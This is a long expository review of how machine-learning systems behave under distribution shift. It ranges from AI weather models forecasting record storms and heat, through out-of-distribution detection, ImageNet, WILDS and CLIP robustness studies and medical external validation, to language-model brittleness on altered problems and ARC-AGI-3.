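For Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on the full data reached Category 5, defined here as a pressure below 970 hPa. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts later, after the storms' pressure had already fallen below the 988 hPa threshold, these networks again predicted that the storms would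 weaken towards the intensities in their training data.

The same networks did as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms, so an average score for the whole planet would not have revealed the problem. Their training data included pressures below 988 hPa in storms outside the tropics, but those storms get their energy differently and have a different relation between pressure and wind.

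The results are more encouraging for networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one basin, the Western Pacific. They could still predict that storms there would intensify, because they had learned from similar storms in other oceans. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data.

### A record in Dubai

In April 2024, Dubai had about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 km across. The maximum there in the training data of three leading AI weather models was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, nevertheless predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead.

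The models may have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they could have drawn on similar storms elsewhere, many of which had at least as much rain and were in the training data. To find out which, the researchers fine-tuned GraphCast on data in which they capped the rainfall of those other storms at 30 mm and left the Dubai data unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai then fell to slightly more than 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly. The original model had apparently relied on storms in other places, which the researchers call translocation.

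This test is harder to interpret than the one with cyclones, because fine-tuning on capped rainfall may teach a network to predict too little rain in heavy storms, which is different from leaving those storms out of its training. But both experiments suggest that a record event in one place may resemble events elsewhere in the training data of a network trained on the whole world.

Networks can mispredict even extremes that resemble ones in their training data. GraphCast predicted peaks of only 30 to 60 mm of rain for five storms that brought 90 mm or more, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. This is partly because networks tend to blur small-scale detail, especially in longer forecasts. Another model, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead.

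### Disagreement over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, many of them at neighbouring points in the same heatwave. GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather mostly beat the leading physics-based model on ordinary days, but the physics-based model beat them on records at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, which Zhang and colleagues took as evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation.

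Two studies in October 2026 disputed this. The three AI models issue a single forecast, and their training penalises squared errors, so at best they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the old record is 41°C, and there is a 70% chance of 38°C and a 30% chance of 43°C. The average is 39.5°C, so a perfect model of this kind would not forecast a record. If someone looks only at the days that reached 43°C, the forecasts will all be 3.5°C too low. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome instead of an average, so it can reach 43°C.

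*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared a physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles. An ensemble is a set of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible outcomes. Of the heat records in 2022, 39–45% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For the AI ensembles, the figures were 9–17% and 11–21%. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also count false alarms.

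*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year. In forecasts two days ahead, their error scores were 18–34% lower than the physics-based ensemble's at the old heat record, and 55–62% lower at a threshold far beyond it. But only 28 observations crossed that higher threshold, and most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On those 28, one of the best AI ensembles did 18% worse than the physics-based one, which had an advantage because it predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Results for wind were mixed, and only one of the AI ensembles outperformed the physics-based one at every threshold and forecast length.

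The advantage of ensembles may be only part of the explanation. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that, after the same statistical recalibration, even single forecasts from GraphCast and FuXi are usually more informative about extremes than those from the physics-based model. The forecasts may therefore be too mild and still indicate correctly when an extreme is likely.

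None of this refutes the cyclone experiment, because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a new local record may resemble weather that a global model has already learned from elsewhere. Recent successes with cyclones don't refute it either. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which covers 178 storms, two operational AI models beat the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. WeatherNext Cyclones, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, was trained on a dedicated cyclone database and predicts storm intensity better than specialised regional models. These results show that AI can forecast rare and violent weather well, but the developers had not withheld the strongest storms from training.

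### Can a system detect unfamiliar inputs?

A wrong answer does less harm if the system gives it low confidence. In a calibrated system, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Calibration depends on the data as well as the system. The rule that tells cows from camels by their backgrounds, calibrated at 95% on its training data, would still give 95% confidence on random backgrounds, where it is right only half the time.

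In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under distribution shift. They found that adjusting a network's confidence after training was not enough, while methods that combine several networks did better. Disagreement among the networks about an input can serve as a warning, but they can also all make the same mistake. Five networks trained on data without strong cyclones, each run from 51 slightly different starting conditions, all predicted that Hurricane Lee would be far weaker than it was.

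Another approach is to reject inputs that look unfamiliar, such as those with confidence below some threshold. Researchers often score such a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random familiar input a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained scored 0.850 when the unfamiliar images were house numbers. Despite that score, a threshold that let through 95% of the familiar photographs also let through 78% of the house numbers.

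Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give all classes equal confidence on images of noise, including the nearby variations it was most confident about. The network classified ordinary photographs just as well as before, and the share of house numbers that passed the threshold fell to 12%. The training helped much less with unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones. For photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, the share stayed at about 71%.

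When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most rejections are false alarms, as with a medical test for a rare disease. If 10 of 1,000 images are house numbers and the rest are ordinary photographs, the original network rejects about two of the house numbers and 50 of the photographs. The improved network rejects about nine of the house numbers, but still rejects 50 photographs.

Detection also has theoretical limits. A detector usually learns only from familiar examples, which do not determine what it should reject. If it was trained on a few breeds of cow, a new breed and a buffalo are both absent from its data, but it should reject only the buffalo. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that in several general settings, no learning method can guarantee a nearly optimal detector, though they note that some of the conditions behind these theorems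 may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by relaxing the requirement that one number of examples be enough in every case. They let the number vary from case to case, which makes several of the impossible problems learnable. However, a developer may not know in advance how many examples a particular case needs.

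### Declining to answer

Detecting an unfamiliar input is useful only if the system then does something different. Kang and colleagues used the drift towards a constant to make a classifier abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer cost 4, and abstaining scored 0, so answering was worthwhile only with a better than 80% chance of being right. They trained a network to predict the score of each option. With ten equally common classes, the average score for choosing any one class is

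0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

while abstaining always scores 0. When an unfamiliar input pushed the network's outputs towards these averages, abstaining became the best option. The network abstained more often as the shift increased, without any training on shifted images. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because its training had never made abstaining the right answer, and it scored much worse on heavily shifted images.

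Language models can abstain by saying that they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, where they work, uses the test to calculate what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. For example, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50% gives wrong answers to 20% of all the questions.

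A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. In one ranking on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%.

The hallucination rate measures how a model responds to missing knowledge, which is only one kind of unfamiliarity. A model can have learned every relevant fact and still apply a rule that no longer holds, such as identifying animals by their backgrounds. In that case, there may be no missing fact to make it abstain.

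## How much accuracy is lost on new images and in new hospitals?

Researchers can count the extra mistakes a classifier makes after a harmful shift by testing it on labelled data from a new source. Tests in 2019 and 2020 found accuracy losses of about 3 to 45 percentage points. The models that scored best on familiar data usually also scored best on new data, but later work showed that this pattern can hold on average and still fail for large groups of images or patients.

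### A second test set for ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years. They might have been favouring designs that happened to suit those images, which would make the scores too high even for new images from the same source. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set in the same way as the original. They collected photographs with roughly the same upload dates from Flickr, which ImageNet's creators had also used, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed a given object. The new set had 10,000 images, and a similar one for CIFAR-10 had 2,000.

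| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet (2012) on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Random features, an older method, on CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. This is evidence against overfitting to the old images, which should have made the latest models gain less on the new images than on the old ones.

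Recht and colleagues suspected that their images were slightly harder. At least ten workers had looked at each candidate image, and the share who selected it (its selection frequency) roughly measured how clearly it showed the object. The team designed the main test set to match the original on this measure. When they used only the ten most frequently selected images for each class, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test set, instead of 12 points lower. The images in both new sets came from the same pool and had correct labels.

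Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was biased. With so few workers per image, some images got a high selection frequency by luck, which made the new set harder than it appeared. After new measurements and a correction for this bias, about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point loss remained unexplained, so most of the drop on ImageNet came from harder images. These images may be harder mainly for models, however, since Recht and colleagues found no significant difference in human accuracy between the old and new CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for the models.

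### Household objects at odd angles

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately varied how objects were photographed. Photographs shared online tend to show chairs upright in dining rooms, so a classifier can learn to rely on that position and setting to recognize a chair. Nearly 6,000 paid workers photographed objects in their own homes. An app assigned each worker a random room, object position and camera angle, so a worker might have to photograph a chair lying on its back in a bathroom. After checking the pictures, the team kept 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object.

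Six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on photos from the ObjectNet dataset than on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 kinds of object. In a preliminary test, seven people averaged about 95%.

The accuracy of one of the networks, ResNet-152, varied by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst object rotations, and 15 between the best and worst camera angles. Using only the favourable settings restored most of the lost accuracy, but a little extra training did not. Fine-tuning the network's last layer on eight ObjectNet pictures per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, whereas eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points on other datasets. With 64 pictures per class, it reached only 50%.

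Part of the loss occurred because many of the pictures contain other objects, and a classifier that names one of those gets no credit. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that cropping the pictures to the intended object improved accuracy by about 10% in one comparison and 20–30% in another, though the scores remained well below those on ImageNet. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) also found that models did significantly better on isolated objects than on whole scenes.

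### Ten shifts from practical applications

ObjectNet's pictures are deliberately unusual, and many other tests of the time used artificial changes such as added noise. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, worked with specialists in fields such as medicine and ecology to assemble ten datasets with shifts that happen in practice. Six of them are shown here:

| Task | What changes | Familiar setting | New setting |
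|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identify animals in camera-trap photographs | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detect heads of wheat | Place and time | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Year, with the score taken from the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Flag toxic comments | From the average to the worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
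| Complete computer code | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% |

The animal scores are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false identifications, averaged over the species. The other scores are accuracies.

Koh and colleagues separated the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the new data, which had complicated the ImageNet result. A model trained in Europe may do badly in North America simply because the North American pictures are harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for instance, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. The team therefore trained a second model on pictures from both continents and tested it on the same North American pictures. Its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the model trained without North American pictures. Since both models were tested on the same pictures, the difficulty of those pictures cannot explain the 13.7-point difference.

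The tumour test compared different slides from the old and new hospitals, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Accuracy in the new hospital also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

WILDS can't show how often real shifts hurt performance, because it includes only datasets where the shift caused a large loss. Koh and colleagues also examined several shifts that caused no appreciable loss, such as a change of location for a system that recognises objects on the road, but left them out.

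### Accuracy on the line

The steady ranking of models on the new ImageNet images is part of a wider pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and, for each shift, plotted every model's accuracy on familiar data (horizontal axis) against its accuracy on the new data (vertical axis). In many cases the points lay close to a straight line, usually below the diagonal on which they would fall if the shift did no harm and the two accuracies were equal.

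The line is straightest on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose that the difficulty of images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that a classifier with skill s gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

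1. This is the same as saying that the classifier is right whenever τ plus a random draw from a standard bell curve is less than s.
2. The sum of the two follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² + 1.
3. The classifier's accuracy over the whole test set is therefore Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Reversing Φ gives the position on the stretched scale:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

This is a linear function of skill. A second test set has its own μ and σ, but each classifier keeps the same skill s, so its position on one test set is a linear function of its position on the other.

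For example, let σ be 0.75 for both test sets, and let the new images be harder by 0.5 on average. Every classifier then moves down by 0.5 / 1.25, or 0.4, on the stretched scale:

| Accuracy on the old images | Position | New position | Accuracy on the new images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.15 | 44% | 16 points |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.88 | 81% | 9 points |
| 98% | 2.05 | 1.65 | 95% | 3 points |

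The best classifier loses far fewer percentage points under the same shift, even though it is not specially adapted to the new images. Recht and colleagues presented this as a plausible model rather than the true explanation.

Miller and colleagues found that the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between 219 models on the new ImageNet images, and 98.4% of the variation between 162 models on satellite images. On CIFAR-10 data, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. More training examples from the same source, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. A line like this predicts a model's error in a new environment, while the inequality from Ben-David and colleagues gives only a ceiling on that error.

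Some shifts produced no such line. Among models that were 95% accurate on tumour slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The line also fit poorly when the team added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, explaining only 44% of the variation. That share rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. A developer can't assume that a line exists without testing several models on labelled data from the new setting.

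Where there is a line, it provides a way to compare models with different starting accuracies. Effective robustness is

accuracy on the new data − accuracy the line predicts

On the ImageNet test sets, the line predicts roughly 1.11 × 80 − 20.2, or 68.6%, for a model that scored 80% on the original images. If the model scored 73% on the new images, its effective robustness would be 4.4 points. A model can have high accuracy on new data and no effective robustness if the line predicts that accuracy from its score on familiar data.

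### CLIP and the drawings in its training data

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, scored far above the line on several tests. It learned from 400 million images and their captions, and it classifies a picture by finding the description that matches it best. One version scored 63.4% on ImageNet photographs and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of objects. A typical network trained on ImageNet gets about 14% of the drawings right, even if it scores somewhat higher than CLIP on the photographs.

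*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that CLIP's robustness to distribution shift came mainly from which images it was trained on, not from the number of images, the use of captions or the training objective. The variety of those images may have taught CLIP more general features, or the collection may already have contained pictures like those in the tests.

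In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web, contained near-copies of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, whereas ImageNet's own training set contained near-copies of only 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the drawings that had near-copies in LAION, but only 35% of those with nothing similar.

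The team then removed 8.3 million of about 200 million training images, so that no remaining image resembled a test drawing more closely than ImageNet's own pictures did. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the drawings, down from 50.2%. It would have scored about 14% if it had followed the trend line for ImageNet-trained networks, so its effective robustness was still about 31 points. Near-copies of the test images explained only a small part of its advantage.

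But many other drawings remained. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of cats. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of the images in a training set filtered this way were drawings, paintings or other renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to collect 57 million images that were almost all photographs. A CLIP model trained only on these did noticeably worse on renditions. The paper concluded that training on web-scale data creates an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation.

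The two experiments are consistent with each other. CLIP can recognise a drawing of a dog without having seen a very similar one, but it benefits greatly from having seen drawings of other things. Similarly, the weather models predicted a record storm in one place because they had learned from storms elsewhere. The improvement helps someone who needs to classify drawings, but it is weaker evidence that CLIP would work well on a kind of image that is rare on the web, such as the output of a new medical scanner.

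### Recognising objects by shape alone

A drawing of a dog has a dog's outline but not its fur, so a classifier that relied mainly on outlines should need few drawings in its training data. In September 2026, a team led by Biyu J. He of New York University published a test in *iScience* of how well neural networks recognize objects by their overall shape. According to *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026), the researchers separately altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture in pictures of cats, butterflies, cars and other things, then showed the pictures to people and to more than 200 networks. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the overall shape identified the object.

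So many networks share this weakness that it is unlikely to come from the design of any one of them. The leading hypothesis is that networks use texture as a shortcut. Voss calls the problem structural, meaning that more data or larger models would not solve it, but the comparison between people and existing networks doesn't establish that. The researchers suggested several remedies, including training on three-dimensional models of objects, but did not measure how much any of them would help.

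### Where the more accurate models do worse

Shortcuts may still do considerable harm in practice even if models that are better on familiar data are also better on new data. Models that depend on shortcuts should pull the line relating the two accuracies downwards. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this line can slope downwards when the training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features.

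Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that an upward line can hide large groups of images for which the slope is downward. An invented example shows how:

| | Share of the new images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | – | 95% | 85% |
| New images, group 1 | 60% | 70% | 74% |
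| New images, group 2 | 40% | 95% | 75% |
| All new images | 100% | 80% | 74.4% |

Model A is better on familiar data and, as the line would predict, on the new images overall. But it is worse on group 1, which makes up most of the new images.

To find such groups, the team trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which of the new images each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, gives every new image an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. It then changes the weights in small steps to make the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the selected images as negative as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight close to the number of images the researchers want to select.

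A search like this could find a meaningless group, because for any two models that make different mistakes, someone could collect the images that only the weaker model gets right. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore selected the images using some models and measured the correlation using others. The negative correlation remained, though it was weaker when the two sets of models had different architectures. Images chosen at random showed the usual positive correlation. Images that most models got wrong showed almost none, so the selected groups were not just difficult or mislabelled pictures.

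In the largest case, models trained on four collections of chest X-rays had to judge whether each X-ray in a fifth showed any abnormality. Across all 71,433 new X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on the old X-rays and accuracy on the new ones was 0.86, but in a selected group of 55,000 it was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest area. With wildlife photographs from a new camera, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 in a group of 1,000, about 16% of the images. That group included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, but bobcats in the middle of a daylight photograph tended to be outside it.

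The largest group of new images with a clearly negative correlation ranged from 6% of the sketches of objects to 75% of the chest X-rays. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". But the study measured a tendency across many models, and a negative correlation doesn't mean that the top model always comes last.

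The straight line still describes average accuracy correctly. But it isn't evidence that shortcuts are harmless, and a hospital can't rely on it to choose the best model for a particular group of patients. Effective robustness has the same limitation, since it is calculated from the same averages. The effect may also depend on how a model was trained. Salaudeen and colleagues found positive correlations on the selected groups when they tested models that learn from images and text, as CLIP does, without further training. They caution that this does not prove that such models avoid shortcuts, because the "familiar" and "new" images may both have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

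### Validation in other hospitals

In medicine, testing a finished model on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed is called external validation. Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, made the sepsis program whose alerts rose at the start of the pandemic. In a well-known example of external validation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested this program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan before the pandemic. Its AUROC for ranking patients with sepsis above those without it was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

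At the alert threshold used in the study, the program flagged 18% of the stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Part of the gap between these results and Epic's figures may come from different definitions of sepsis and its onset, so the gap doesn't measure distribution shift alone. Still, Epic's figures were a poor guide to the program's performance in Michigan.

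More recent evidence comes from models that use brain scans to distinguish glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, from metastases, which have spread there from elsewhere. Surgeons and oncologists treat the two differently. *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that covered 39 studies and 11,558 patients. The models calculate numerical features from the scans, such as measures of texture, and these features can vary with the scanner and its settings.

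| | Internal validation | External validation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88.9% | 83.8% |
| Specificity | 83.0% | 80.7% |

Sensitivity fell by about 5 percentage points and specificity by about 2. The drop in sensitivity means that the share of missed cases rose from 11.1% to 16.2%, an increase of nearly half. These are averages over many studies, and if some studies had no external validation, the two columns cover partly different sets of models. The fall at a particular hospital can also be much larger than the average.

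The models identified only 70.6% of metastases when lymphoma, another brain cancer, was a third possibility. That figure reflects the harder task as well as any change of hospital, so it doesn't show a further loss from distribution shift.

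## Are today's language models brittle in unfamiliar situations?

In the hospital studies, researchers knew which patients a model had been trained on, so they could tell familiar data from new data. This is much harder with a large language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text. Its training data include much of the public web, and developers mostly don't disclose them. If the model answers a question correctly, it may have worked out the answer or seen the question before.

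Researchers get around this by training small models on data they control, or by giving large models altered or newly written problems. By late 2026, the best models did very well on most of these tests, including games with no instructions and open problems in mathematics. But they still occasionally made mistakes on questions most people find easy, especially questions about pictures.

### Small models with known training data

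In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each training example listed a randomly scrambled board, followed by the moves a conventional program made to solve it. After training on a million examples, the model solved 99.9% of new random boards. It can't have memorised these boards, because there are more than 10 trillion possible ones.

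Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few wrong moves and lost by trying to slide a blocked tile. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Random boards are almost never this easy. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million training boards would probably include none. The training data contained the last move of a million solutions, but probably always after a long list of earlier moves and never directly after the starting board. A test on random boards has the same gap as the training data, so the score of 99.9% did not reveal the problem.

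*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic study of this kind. It examined chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers trained language models from scratch in an artificial setting, then changed the task, the length of the problems or the format of the question. The models reasoned well under the conditions of their training but not beyond them, and the researchers called such reasoning a "brittle mirage". The arithmetic networks that Yang and colleagues trained failed similarly on longer calculations.

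It is unclear how far these results apply to large models. A large model's training data, drawn from much of the web, includes problems of many lengths and formats, so it may cover changes that fall outside a small model's training data. A large model may also learn general methods that a small one doesn't. The experiments show that training on worked solutions can produce this kind of failure, but they can't be used to estimate how often commercial models fail this way.

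### Altered problems

One way to check whether a large model is relying on memory is to change a well-known kind of problem slightly. Here is an invented example:

*Maya picks 30 apples on Friday and twice as many on Saturday. Five of Saturday's apples are smaller than usual. How many apples did she pick?*

The answer is 90, since the size of the apples doesn't matter. But school problems rarely include a number the solver doesn't need. A model that has learned to use every number might subtract 5 and answer 85.

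In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested the models of the time with changes like this. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, into templates to generate versions with different names and numbers. Accuracy fell when they changed the numbers, and fell much further, by up to 65 percentage points, when they added an irrelevant clause like the one about the small apples. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length, lost less than 20 points.

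The smaller drops are hard to interpret. Each set had 100 questions, and if a model has an 80% chance of getting any one of them right, its score will vary from set to set with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. A difference of two or three points between the original set and an altered one could therefore be chance. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which is a different problem from brittleness. Neither objection can explain a loss of 65 points, although some people might also hesitate over the small apples, since they would expect the detail to matter.

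### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The models in that study are now more than two years old. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to test 18 recent models in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions in families of four, each with one original and three close variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

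The five best models did as follows:

| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| A correct answer on a single try | 96–98% |
| Success within four tries, scored by family | 100% |
| Consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a family | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

The last two rows were 80 points apart for one of the other models.

Random slips could account for the drop from about 97% to 86%, so the drop doesn't show that the variants confused the models. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴), and longer runs less often. Such slips still matter to anyone who wants to use a model without checking its work, but they differ from the failure in the 15 puzzle, where the model was consistently wrong about a particular kind of board.

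Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The models therefore probably make fewer mistakes on everyday easy questions than on these.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many questions involved pictures, but extra reasoning also helped much less with visual questions than with text, because it is little use once a model has misread the image. Other tests have found the same weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent failures on a set of 2,876 visual questions designed to be easy for people. In *StateSight* (2026), which tests whether models can work out a spatial arrangement from an image, the most common error was misreading the image, followed by faulty reasoning.

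### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, test how models handle unfamiliar situations more directly than a picture of coffee mugs does. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few examples of how one coloured grid changes into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, the model plays simple games and has to discover their rules and goals. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so it can't do well by trying everything.

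In the spring, the best models could hardly play these games at all. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The following scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
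| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small solve the grid puzzles almost equally well, but one can play most of the games and the other almost none. Success on one kind of new problem is therefore a poor predictor of success on another, at least for the smaller models.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize compared the model, released in September, with about 500 members of the public. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, which makes it harder to beat, but beating it doesn't mean beating the best players. ARC Prize had originally used the second-best person as its standard, but a lucky early choice could then affect the comparison too much, as it explains in *Measuring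 Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

These results depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second harness also preserves the model's own reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. GPT-6 Astra scored as follows at three of its settings for how much to reason:

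| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same is true of later models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the other one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

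The harness also explains much of GPT-5.6's poor result in July. The result puzzled OpenAI because the same model had recently solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness that has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 scored 95% on the public games without any change to its weights.

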